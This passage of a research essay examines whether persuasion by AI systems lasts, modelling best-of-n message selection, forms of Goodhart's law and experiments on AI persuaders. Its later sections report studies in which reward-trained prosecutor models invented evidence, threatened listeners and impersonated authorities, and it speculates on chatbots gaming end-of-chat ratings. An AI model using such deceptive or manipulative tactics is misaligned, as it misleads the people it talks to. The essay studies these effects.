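The evidence that dissonance explains this change is mixed. Students who argued against their own views reported more discomfort and inner conflict, but among those who were free to refuse, the students who felt more discomfort ended up less favorable to the policy. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues also consider self-persuasion, in which people think of reasons for a position and find some of them convincing. If that happened here, the act mattered because it involved making a case, and clicking "sign" on a petition wouldn't have the same effect.

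The students answered immediately after writing, so the replication can't show whether the new attitude lasted until the next day. It also can't rule out that some students wanted their answers to match what they had just written.

### Does one act lead to another?

A brief influence could keep affecting what a person does without changing what they believe. Salespeople rely on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which they ask for something small and later for something larger. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone ask California homeowners to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly billboard on the same subject in their front yard. About 76% of the homeowners who had received the first request agreed to the billboard, compared with 17% of those who had not been asked before.

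Later experiments found much smaller effects. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the average effect was weak, and nearly half the studies found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Most of these experiments also end with the second request, so they show that agreeing to one request can make people more likely to agree to another, but not that it starts a lasting pattern.

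Voting allows a longer test, because public records show who voted in each election. Before the 1998 US election, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Ron Shachar randomly assigned about 25,000 registered voters in New Haven to receive encouragement to vote, by mail or in person, or no encouragement. The encouragement raised turnout that November and also in the local elections a year later, although the researchers hadn't contacted anyone again.

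To estimate the effect of voting itself, researchers divide the increase in the later election by the increase in the earlier one. If a letter raises turnout by 5 percentage points this year and by 1 point next year, the calculation is

1 ÷ 5 = 20%

so voting this year would make a person who voted only because of the letter 20 percentage points more likely to vote next year. The calculation assumes that the letter affects the second election only by getting people to vote in the first. If some people simply remember the letter a year later, the estimate is too high.

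Even if the assumption holds, people may vote again for reasons other than habit in the psychological sense. Campaigns can see who voted last time and often concentrate on those people. Someone who votes once may therefore get more letters and visits before the next election, and vote again because of them.

People don't always repeat something they were persuaded to do once. AI's effect on donations to Save the Children, for instance, was no longer detectable when people could give again months later. This may be because people feel that one gift is enough, whereas having voted once doesn't excuse them from voting in the next election.

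A single act of compliance can therefore produce a small immediate change in attitude, at least when the person has to argue for the position. It can also make similar acts more likely, sometimes a year later. Neither effect is reliable, and there is little evidence here that a click or signature alone creates a lasting belief.

### Changed surroundings

In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, but the teachers and the most admired older students were liberal. In 1936, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, compared with about 15% of students in their last two years.

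Newcomb followed up with the women about 25 years later. Most had stayed liberal, and most supported John F. Kennedy in 1960, which was unusual for women of their class. Another follow-up in the 1980s found that the difference had largely lasted into old age. Newcomb's explanation was that after college changed their opinions, the women chose husbands and friends who shared their new views, which helped keep those views in place.

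The women at Bennington had chosen an experimental college, so they may already have been more open to liberal ideas than their parents were. The country was also moving left during the Depression. Several years at a small college isn't a brief influence, so Bennington mostly shows how a change can last once it has happened.

People can change their surroundings much faster on social media, where following an account takes one click. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders these posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow.

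People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and feelings toward the other party didn't change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had almost no effect on attitudes (0.02 standard deviations).

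Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account. On the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than users who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same posts.

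The experiment doesn't show that the attitudes the algorithm changed stayed changed once it was gone, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. One result comes from users who had chosen the chronological feed and the other from users who had kept the default, and these groups may respond differently. Researchers also surveyed everyone at the end of the seven weeks, while they were still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the new attitudes lasted.

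The new accounts probably don't preserve all of the change either, though they may preserve part of it. If the whole average shift of 0.12 standard deviations came from the extra 3.7% of users who followed a conservative account, those users would have had to move by more than three standard deviations on average (0.12 ÷ 0.037), which is implausibly far. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and users who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them. To test the accounts' effect directly, researchers could switch the algorithm on for some weeks, switch it off, and then remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users.

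Experiments in which people left Facebook give the explanation some indirect support. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization, whereas replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one in 2020 had no detectable political effect. Leaving removes both the algorithm and the posts from accounts people follow.

Once people have chosen whom to follow, a brief message may not be enough to change their choice. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment with people who followed sources of misinformation, found that nudges didn't change their networks. An accidental change in whom people follow could therefore be hard to reverse, but a persuader also can't count on causing such a change with a single message.

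### Which of these could a search for agreement set off by accident?

An AI system optimized for immediate agreement would encourage careful thought only where doing so won more agreement on the spot. Careful thought makes a strong argument more persuasive, but it also helps people find the flaws in a weak one. Telling stories without judging the listener might also win immediate agreement, but the canvassing experiments don't show how much, because nobody measured attitudes at the door.

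Getting people to argue for a position is easier to discover by accident. Writing a short essay moved students' attitudes within minutes, even toward a policy they strongly opposed. A chatbot rewarded for the rating at the end of a chat could therefore learn to ask, "What would be the best reason to build the tram?" It could learn this from the higher scores that followed such questions, without any theory of self-persuasion. It is unknown whether the extra agreement would last.

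A change in people's surroundings is the most plausible way for a persuader to have a lasting effect without planning to, provided that it is scored on something like follows or subscriptions. These are as easy to win in the moment as a friendly rating, and they keep influencing people after the persuader has left. A system rewarded only for what people say at the end of a chat would have no incentive to change their surroundings, unless people came back so often that the chatbot became part of those surroundings.

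The petition experiments may already have set off a change of this kind. Signing meant agreeing to receive updates, so the AI that collected signatures also put more people on mailing lists. Many of them may have unsubscribed after the first email. For the others, one click at the end of a seven-minute chat could lead to years of messages from the campaign, which might do more to keep their support than anything the AI said.

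## What happens when messages are selected for their immediate effect?

Suppose the tram campaign writes twelve draft messages, tests each on a different group of residents, and sends everyone the draft with the largest immediate effect. This is best-of-n selection with n = 12. Whether the winning draft also does well a month later depends on how the drafts differ, and a small model can make this precise.

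### Choosing the best of twelve

For each draft, let I be the immediate effect, D the part that remains after a month, and T the part that fades by then:

I = D + T

That is true by definition. The simplest assumption is that D and T are normally distributed (bell-shaped) across drafts and independent, so a draft with a large D is no more likely than the others to have a large T. If their standard deviations are σ_D and σ_T, the standard deviation of I is √(σ_D² + σ_T²).

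The best of n drafts beats the average draft by about m standard deviations, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For twelve drafts, m is about 1.63. The expected gain in immediate effect is therefore

m × √(σ_D² + σ_T²)

Only some of this gain lasts. Under these assumptions, D makes up a share σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_T²) of the winner's expected lead, which is the same as its share of the variance in I. Multiplying the two expressions gives the lasting gain:

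m × σ_D² / √(σ_D² + σ_T²)

Suppose σ_D is 1 percentage point and σ_T is 2. The standard deviation of I is then √5, or about 2.24 points. The winner's immediate effect is about 3.6 points above average (1.63 × 2.24), and a fifth of that lead, about 0.7 points, lasts.

If the average draft has an immediate effect of 6 points and a lasting effect of 2, the winning draft has an immediate effect of about 9.6 and a lasting effect of about 2.7. Retention falls from 33% to 28%, but the lasting effect is still about a third larger than the average draft's. Selecting on the immediate effect does no harm here, but it gains only 0.7 lasting points, compared with 1.6 for a campaign that could choose by D directly.

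An AI system could write far more than twelve drafts. With the same standard deviations, the gains grow slowly:

| Drafts | Gain in immediate effect | Gain in lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 pp | 0.3 pp |
| 12 | 3.6 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 100 | 5.6 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 1,000 | 7.2 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 pp | 2.2 pp |

Choosing the best of a million drafts gains only about three times as much as choosing the best of twelve. A better writer could do more by producing drafts that are better on average or more varied. Nobody could test a million drafts on real people, so the system would have to predict their effects. If its predictions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the best of twelve would gain 2.7 points immediately and 0.5 points that last.

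### When the two parts are linked

D and T may well be related. If ρ is the correlation between them across drafts, the lasting gain becomes

m × (σ_D² + ρσ_Dσ_T) / √(σ_D² + σ_T² + 2ρσ_Dσ_T)

With twelve drafts and the same standard deviations as before, the results are very different:

| Correlation between D and T | Gain in immediate effect | Gain in lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every draft retains a third) | 4.9 pp | 1.6 pp |
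| 0 | 3.6 pp | 0.7 pp |
| −0.5 | 2.8 pp | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.2 pp | −0.7 pp |

If every draft retains the same share of its effect, the draft that scores best today will also be best a month from now, so the proxy is harmless. If the link is negative enough that ρ is below −σ_D/σ_T, which is −0.5 in this example, the campaign would do better to pick a draft at random.

Immediate and lasting effects would be negatively linked if a message had to give up one to get the other. In a ten-minute chat, for example, flattering a resident leaves less time to tell her where the tram would stop. Pressure could also create a negative link if she raises her rating to end the conversation and resents the tram afterward.

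The evidence is limited and mixed. Coppock found essentially no relation between the size of an effect and its retention. If that also held among drafts of one message, the winning draft's lead would shrink by about the same proportion as any other effect. At his average retention of 44%, 1.6 of the 3.6 points would last, which is as much as a campaign could gain by choosing on D itself in the independent case. But his 18 experiments covered different subjects, and drafts promoting the same tram may behave differently. The comparison of GPT-4o's conversations with its written messages is closer to a choice between drafts, because GPT-4o argued for the same positions in both. The conversations led by 2.9 points at first, but nearly all of that lead had disappeared a month later.

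### Rare messages with very large effects

Normal distributions produce few extreme values. Suppose instead that one draft in a thousand contains a trick, such as making disagreement seem heartless, that adds 30 points to the immediate effect and nothing to the lasting effect. D and T are otherwise independent and vary as before. A draft with the trick will beat practically every draft without it, however little of its effect lasts.

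| Drafts | Gain in immediate effect | Gain in lasting effect | Lasting gain if no draft had the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0 pp | 0.7 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 100 | 7.9 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 1,000 | 22 pp | 0.6 pp | 1.4 pp |

A pool of 1,000 drafts has a 63% chance of containing the trick at least once. Picking the draft with the highest immediate score from that pool produces, on average, a smaller lasting effect than picking from 100 drafts, or even from twelve, although the immediate score is very high.

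If all tricks were equally strong, a much larger pool would contain several of them, and D would again help decide which one was selected. The lasting gain disappears permanently only if increasingly large pools continue to contain stronger tricks. This can happen when T is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the quantity wanted and X is the error. In the tram example, V is D and X is T. Suppose someone accepts only messages that score at least t, and keeps raising t. If X is independent of V and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and large values of V are sufficiently rarer than large values of X, then

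E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

So even the most extreme selection gains nothing. When the sum is enormous, by far the most likely reason is that X is enormous, and V can then be almost anything. If the tail of X instead falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without bound as selection becomes more extreme.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure too hard is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which occurs.

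Light tails don't guarantee a good result if V and X are dependent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal and the error is zero, except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error varies widely. For instance, messages with unusually large or small lasting effects might be plain fact sheets whose scores match those effects exactly, while the scores of mediocre messages depend on charm. The highest scores then all go to charming mediocre messages. As selection gets harder, V approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best mediocre messages need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, harder selection eventually stops helping.

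Gains in agreement on a 0–100 scale can't have a true heavy tail, because someone who starts at 40 can't rise by more than 60 points, but they could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. The experiments with expert persuaders found no trick as strong as the one in the table, and the largest gain from AI was 13.9 points. But a study that compares a few dozen drafts would usually miss a trick that appears once in a thousand.

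### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures that come under Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

The model with independent normal distributions is an example of regressional Goodhart. A high score partly reflects the goal and partly noise, so the winner is predictably worse than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, nevertheless rates it the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. In the tram example, the campaign would count only a fifth of each draft's lead over the average. This corrects the forecast, but the same draft still wins because every lead shrinks by the same proportion. To pick a better draft, the campaign would need to know which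 kinds of message retain more of their effect.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The same happens with the drafts that use the trick. Ordinary drafts with a higher immediate effect tend to have a higher lasting effect too, but the top drafts in a large pool score high because of the trick.

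A negative link between D and T is harder to classify. If it holds across all drafts and is strong enough, the immediate effect was a bad proxy even before selection. If it appears only among the best drafts, the problem is extremal. This could happen, for instance, if those drafts have no room left, so adding flattery means cutting reasons.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone only picks from finished drafts, but causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the measure or its causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Better answers tend to be longer because informative answers need more words, but someone who uses length as the measure will get longer answers that are no better. Similarly, suppose residents who think hard about the tram give higher ratings and keep their new view. A chatbot that ends with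 "So you'd say about 60 now?" may get the higher rating without getting residents to think hard.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent has different goals from the person using the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A copywriter paid for each point of immediate agreement has a similar incentive to write for the test, and an AI system that can understand how its developers score it might too, even if neither wants the campaign to fail.

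### Asking people which message is more persuasive

People who design health and political campaigns have been selecting messages for decades, often by showing drafts to members of the audience and asking how persuasive or convincing each one is. These ratings are an even quicker proxy for a message's effect than change in attitude.

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) seemed to justify this in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that such ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

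In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages and found that the higher-rated message was actually more persuasive in 58% of them, which wasn't significantly different from chance. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the ratings could be somewhat useful, but not very. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ratings and their actual persuasiveness was −0.05.

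Both findings can be true because the correlation of 0.41 compares people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages. Suppose three residents read a story about the tram and three similar residents read a fact sheet:

| | Rated persuasiveness of the message | Support for the tram afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Story, supporter | 90 | 80 |
| Story, undecided | 60 | 50 |
| Story, opponent | 30 | 20 |
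| Fact sheet, supporter | 80 | 90 |
| Fact sheet, undecided | 50 | 60 |
| Fact sheet, opponent | 20 | 30 |

Across the six people, the correlation between the two columns is 0.92. Yet the story has a higher average rating (60 against 50) but leaves people less supportive (50 against 60), so a campaign that chose its message by rating would end up with less support.

O'Keefe suggests that the ratings reflect how ready people already are to change. A smoker who has set a date to quit finds an antismoking ad convincing and later quits, while a committed smoker finds the same ad stupid and keeps smoking. Ratings would then correlate positively with quitting even if the ad had no effect on either smoker. In several studies, nonsmokers rated antismoking messages as more effective than smokers did, which fits his explanation.

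Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, defend the ratings. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping ads or control videos at three visits over three weeks. The ads made the adolescents less susceptible to vaping, and ratings from the first visit predicted susceptibility at every visit. Ratings of the ad's likely effect on the viewer's own behavior predicted susceptibility better than ratings of the message itself. However, ratings that can distinguish anti-vaping ads from control videos may still be useless for choosing the better of two anti-vaping ads, and the predictions for individual viewers are open to O'Keefe's objection.

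Measuring the change in attitude is a better test, and O'Keefe himself recommends using attitudes and intentions to predict which message will change behavior. Expert judgment isn't a good substitute for measurement. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues.

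### Testing campaign ads before they air

For the 2018 and 2020 elections, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning groups paid the technology company Swayable to test video ads in online experiments. Swayable later gave political scientists its full archive of tests on candidate ads, with 146 experiments and 617 ads, so campaigns couldn't hold back the tests that had gone badly. In each experiment, people watched either one of the ads or an unrelated public service announcement. Immediately afterward, most rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

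Measured effects would differ somewhat by chance even if all ads were equally good. The political scientists removed this sampling error to estimate how much the true effects vary. The last column below applies the formula for the best of twelve, assuming that effects are normally distributed and that tests have no error.

| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of twelve |
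|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 4.7 pp |
| 2020, except presidential | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 1.3 pp |

Choosing messages by testing them gains less when the tests have ordinary sample sizes. If each presidential ad's measured effect had a standard error of 1 point, choosing the best of twelve would gain about 0.14 points instead of 0.5, because chance would mostly determine which ad scored highest.

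On average across the three groups of races, the standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, which makes testing worth paying for. In the political scientists' simulations, campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million should spend about 10–13% of the money on testing. Rich campaigns benefit more because they can afford better tests and have more airtime for the winning ad. The simulations assume that a vote costs $200 without testing. With testing, the best-funded campaigns pay about $50 less per vote than small ones.

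Campaigns can't easily replace these tests with rules about what works. The political scientists had assistants code the ads for features such as tone, messenger and use of facts, then checked 39 times whether a feature predicted an ad's effect. Only one result was significant and had the same sign in every set of elections they had data for. In both sets of races in 2020, ads that pushed harder made viewers like the candidate more, but they didn't consistently have a larger effect on vote choice. A campaign that selected ads for likability that year would have tended to select pushy ones. We don't know whether pushiness adds to D or only to T.

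The archive contains only immediate effects. To convert them into votes, the political scientists assume in their simulations that the average effect of ads and the differences between ads shrink by the same proportion between the survey and the election. This is constant retention, under which immediate effects are a harmless proxy for lasting ones. They acknowledge the assumption and write that, as far as they know, nobody has tested it.

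How much selection raises the lasting effect depends on how the part of an ad's effect that lasts (D) is related to the part that fades (T). Suppose that a tenth of the average ad's effect lasts, which is near the top of the range for presidential ads in 2000, and that the immediate effect and D each have a standard deviation equal to 51% of their average. Choosing the ad with the largest immediate effect out of twelve then raises the immediate effect by 83% (1.63 × 0.51). The lasting effect also rises by 83% if every ad retains the same share of its effect, but by only about 8% if D and T are independent. For example, if the average immediate effect is 100, its standard deviation is 51, the average of D is 10, and the standard deviation of D is 5.1. With independence, the lasting gain is 1.63 × 5.1² / 51 = 0.83, or 8% of 10.

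The difference hardly matters for an ad that airs the night before the vote, but it could determine whether the test was worth the money for an ad that airs in September.

The political scientists also reanalyzed experiments that tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart. Ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. This is good evidence that a persuasive ad remains persuasive when people see it afresh, but it doesn't show whether anyone was still persuaded by the first viewing.

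### Contests whose winners fade

Psychologists have tested interventions for their immediate effect and then followed up on the ones that worked. In *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, Lai and colleagues (2014) tested 17 short interventions meant to weaken people's automatic preference for white people over Black people. They measured this preference with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and words into categories. Eight interventions reduced the preference immediately. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, showing people examples that contradict a stereotype was among the approaches that worked, while only one of five appeals to egalitarian values did.

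The second part of *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016) tested the eight winners and a sham intervention on 6,321 people. All nine reduced the preference immediately, but none had an effect several hours to several days later. The sham lowered the score even though it wasn't a real attempt to change anyone's preferences, so a lower score may not mean that preferences changed.

In the model's terms, D was close to zero for all the winners, so no method of choosing among them could have found a lasting effect. The contest may also have eliminated interventions with longer-lasting effects. One group of losing interventions asked people to take the perspective of a Black person, and the deep canvassing experiments later found lasting effects from hearing about the experiences of someone in another group. But those experiments used longer conversations and asked about openly stated attitudes,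 so the effects of the losing interventions might have faded just as fast as the winners' did. Finding out would have required following up the losing interventions too.

Similarly, treatments that reduce hostility between American political parties don't necessarily reduce support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals with the help of an expert panel and tested them on 32,059 people. Twenty-three reduced hostility, by up to 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. The best treatments for one outcome were generally not the best for the other, even though both outcomes were measured immediately. Voelkel and colleagues state that they weren't looking for treatments that would produce large and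 lasting change from a single viewing.

*Why Depolarization is Hard*, a meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues, found that the average effect of depolarization treatments faded within two weeks. Sean Westwood, the senior author, argues in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that this happens because efforts aimed at individuals are working against political and media systems that reward outrage. If those systems wear down every treatment's effect at the same rate, it is still right to choose the treatment with the largest immediate effect, but very little of that effect will last.

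### How much does retention differ between messages?

Nobody has measured well how much retention varies between drafts, and the model's predictions depend on it. Averages such as Coppock's 44% don't show it, because the same average could come from twelve drafts that each retain 44% of their immediate effect or from a mixture of drafts that retain nearly all of it and drafts that retain nearly none. The predictions also depend on whether the drafts with the largest immediate effects tend to retain less.

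Noise makes retention look as if it varies more between drafts than it does. Even if two drafts have the same true effects, one draft's effect will seem to last longer by chance. Researchers would have to subtract the variation due to sampling error, as the political scientists did for the immediate effects of ads. They should also measure a draft's immediate and lasting effects on different people. If the same people were used for both, and they happened to like trams more than their answers before the chat showed, both estimates would be too high. The immediate effect would then look like a better proxy for the lasting effect than it is.

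The measurement would take many participants. Suppose ratings of the tram have a standard deviation of 30 points, and ratings before the message correlate at 0.8 with ratings a month later. Adjusting for the earlier ratings leaves a standard deviation of 18 points (30 × √(1 − 0.8²)). To estimate the difference between two drafts' lasting effects with a standard error of half a point, researchers would need about 2,600 people per draft to answer the follow-up (2 × 18² / 0.5²). Twelve drafts would require about 31,000 people, plus separate groups to measure the immediate effects.

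A study of this size is possible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited a similar number of people, but split them among many models and issues. Twelve drafts about one issue would be enough for a rough first estimate of how retention varies.

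## What do AI systems learn when rewarded for immediate response?

A real experiment used a method similar to the tram campaign's choice of the best of twelve drafts. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn of a conversation. A reward model then predicted a score for how persuasive each reply would be to the listener, and the system picked the reply with the highest score.

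### Selecting every reply for its predicted effect

To train their reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 political conversations between people and AI and cut each one off after every turn. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how much the whole conversation would change the person's attitude. According to their supplement, they also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person gave the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the person rated the conversation afterward, in order to prevent overfitting. All of these outcomes occurred during the conversation or right after it.

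Selection helped some models much more than others:

| Models writing the replies | Immediate effect without selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (two sizes of Llama 3.1) | 7.3 pp | 2.32 pp |
| Frontier models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 9.8 pp | 0.63 pp |

Selecting among candidate replies raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching GPT-4o without selection. Frontier models may have gained less because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy, and they expect choosing across strategies to work better.

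The researchers got about the same gain as the one for open models with a much simpler method. Across all three experiments, instructing models to rely on facts and evidence raised their effect by 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving systems the person's initial view, and in some versions their age, party and education, added only 0.43 points on average. At least in these experiments, information about what persuades people in general mattered more than information about the particular listener. This is a problem for the argument from prediction and search, which relies on a good model of that listener.

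Selection also led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by about 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models that make more claims may run out of reliable facts.

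The extra claims don't explain much of the gain either. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points of additional attitude change, so 1.15 claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or 15% of the 2.32 points. A figure from comparing strategies may not carry over to selection, but if it's roughly right, most of the gain came from something else in the replies. The reward model may have preferred better-chosen facts, or it may have preferred flattery, and there is reason to expect the first to last longer than the second.

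Training on immediate attitude change doesn't always increase it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. The texts came from GPT-4 or from successive versions of a small Llama model, and a control group read neutral texts. Training the Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous version. The researchers then used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to favor the one whose reader's attitude had changed more. This added only 0.03 standard deviations.

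Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Selection helped, but imitating their most persuasive conversations had no detectable benefit. I wouldn't make much of the conflict. Dalmiere and colleagues had about 167 people per group, so they could have missed a gain of 0.2. Their training pairs were also noisy, because one reader can change their mind more than another for reasons unrelated to the argument. And unlike in most other experiments, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones.

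### The missing follow-up

These experiments provide no direct test of whether selecting an AI system's replies for immediate effect also increases their lasting effect. The one-month follow-up covered only conversations without the reward model, and the supplement reports no later survey for the two experiments that used it.

Such a study would be large but possible. If the gain for open models faded as GPT-4o's effect did, about 40% of the 2.32 points, or 0.93 points, would remain after a month. If people's later ratings again have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for their first ones, researchers would need about 5,900 people in each of two groups to answer the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (2 × 18² × (2.8/0.93)²). The second experiment alone had 27,605 participants, although it divided them among many more than two conditions.

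### Rewarding a prosecutor for moving a simulated juror

A reward model that picks from twelve replies can only pick one that the underlying model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning changes the underlying model, so replies that were very rare can become typical.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning on two small Qwen models. They built 1,221 games from real criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained was the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence to draw on. A larger Qwen model was the juror. After each of three rounds, the juror stated how likely it was to convict, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

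final probability − initial probability

No one instructed the prosecutor to lie, but the reward did not discourage lying. The table shows the results over 100 training steps with a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the juror's probability, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in the juror's probability, larger model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
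| Invented claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

A rise of 0.86 from 0.1 puts the average juror at 0.96, close to certain conviction. The number of different misaligned tactics per game also rose by more than 25%. Wei and colleagues count 11 tactics as misaligned, including misrepresenting real evidence, threatening the listener and impersonating an authority.

The researchers also tested the same models in two settings outside the training, as a seller who wants a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist who advises a patient. In both, the models invented substantially more claims than they had before the courtroom training, and for the larger model the number more than doubled.

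Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games to see why the training favored fabrication, looking for links between tactics and the juror's final probability. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief had some of the strongest links, but so did some legitimate tactics, such as appeals to logic. Honest arguments could therefore also earn a high reward, and training could reinforce whichever tactics the model found more easily.

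False claims helped here but not in the experiment with the larger Llama model. This may be because a prosecutor with a short list of evidence quickly runs out of true things to say, while someone arguing about a national policy can almost always find another true fact. The listeners also differed, and a language model may believe claims that a person would question.

Some of the invention was probably not deliberate, because training seems to have made the models less able to tell evidence from invention, as well as more likely to invent. The researchers took claims the models had made up and asked the models whether the claims were true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognizing inventions, even though the inventions became more obvious. They did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial, while acting as prosecutor.

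The models were small, and the same Qwen model was both the juror and the judge of which claims were invented, so the exact counts may be unreliable. But counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from one to more than six.

### Attempts to stop the invention

Before reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues first tried instructing the models on which tactics were acceptable and which were not. This reduced misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training on examples of honest persuasion reduced them by up to 45%. But the models quickly went back to misaligned tactics once they were rewarded for persuading the juror. In some cases, they correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

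A penalty in the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic used in a game, so a tactic had to raise the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. The penalty cut misaligned tactics by more than half, but it also greatly reduced the gain in persuasion. The juror's shift grew by about 27% over training, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one without a penalty.

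Pressure and other coercive tactics fell more than distortion of the facts. The design of the penalty may have contributed to this, since a game with one invented claim received the same penalty as a game with six.

The best results came from combining the instructions, the penalty and examples of honest persuasion written by GPT-5.4-mini. On its own, teaching the models to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at detection but barely changed how many misaligned tactics they used.

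### A simulated listener has no next month

The simulated juror exists for three rounds, and then the training program computes the reward and starts the next game. No juror remains who could later forget the argument, hear from the defense or regret the verdict. In the selection model, this means the juror's response has no lasting part. A researcher could ask the juror model to answer as if a month had passed, but the answer would only be the model's prediction of how people forget.

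Simulated listeners can also be poor guides to how people respond right away. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested chatbots and written statements meant to encourage environmentally friendly behavior. Their listeners were about 1,200 Americans, the same number of AI listeners with the traits of those Americans, and the same number of AI listeners with invented traits. Here are some of the average changes, converted to points out of 100:

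| | Real people | AI with real people's traits | AI with invented traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

The AI listeners changed a lot while the people barely changed, which Doudkin and colleagues call the "synthetic persuasion paradox". The gap may be unusually large, because chatbots in several other experiments moved people by around ten points on political issues.

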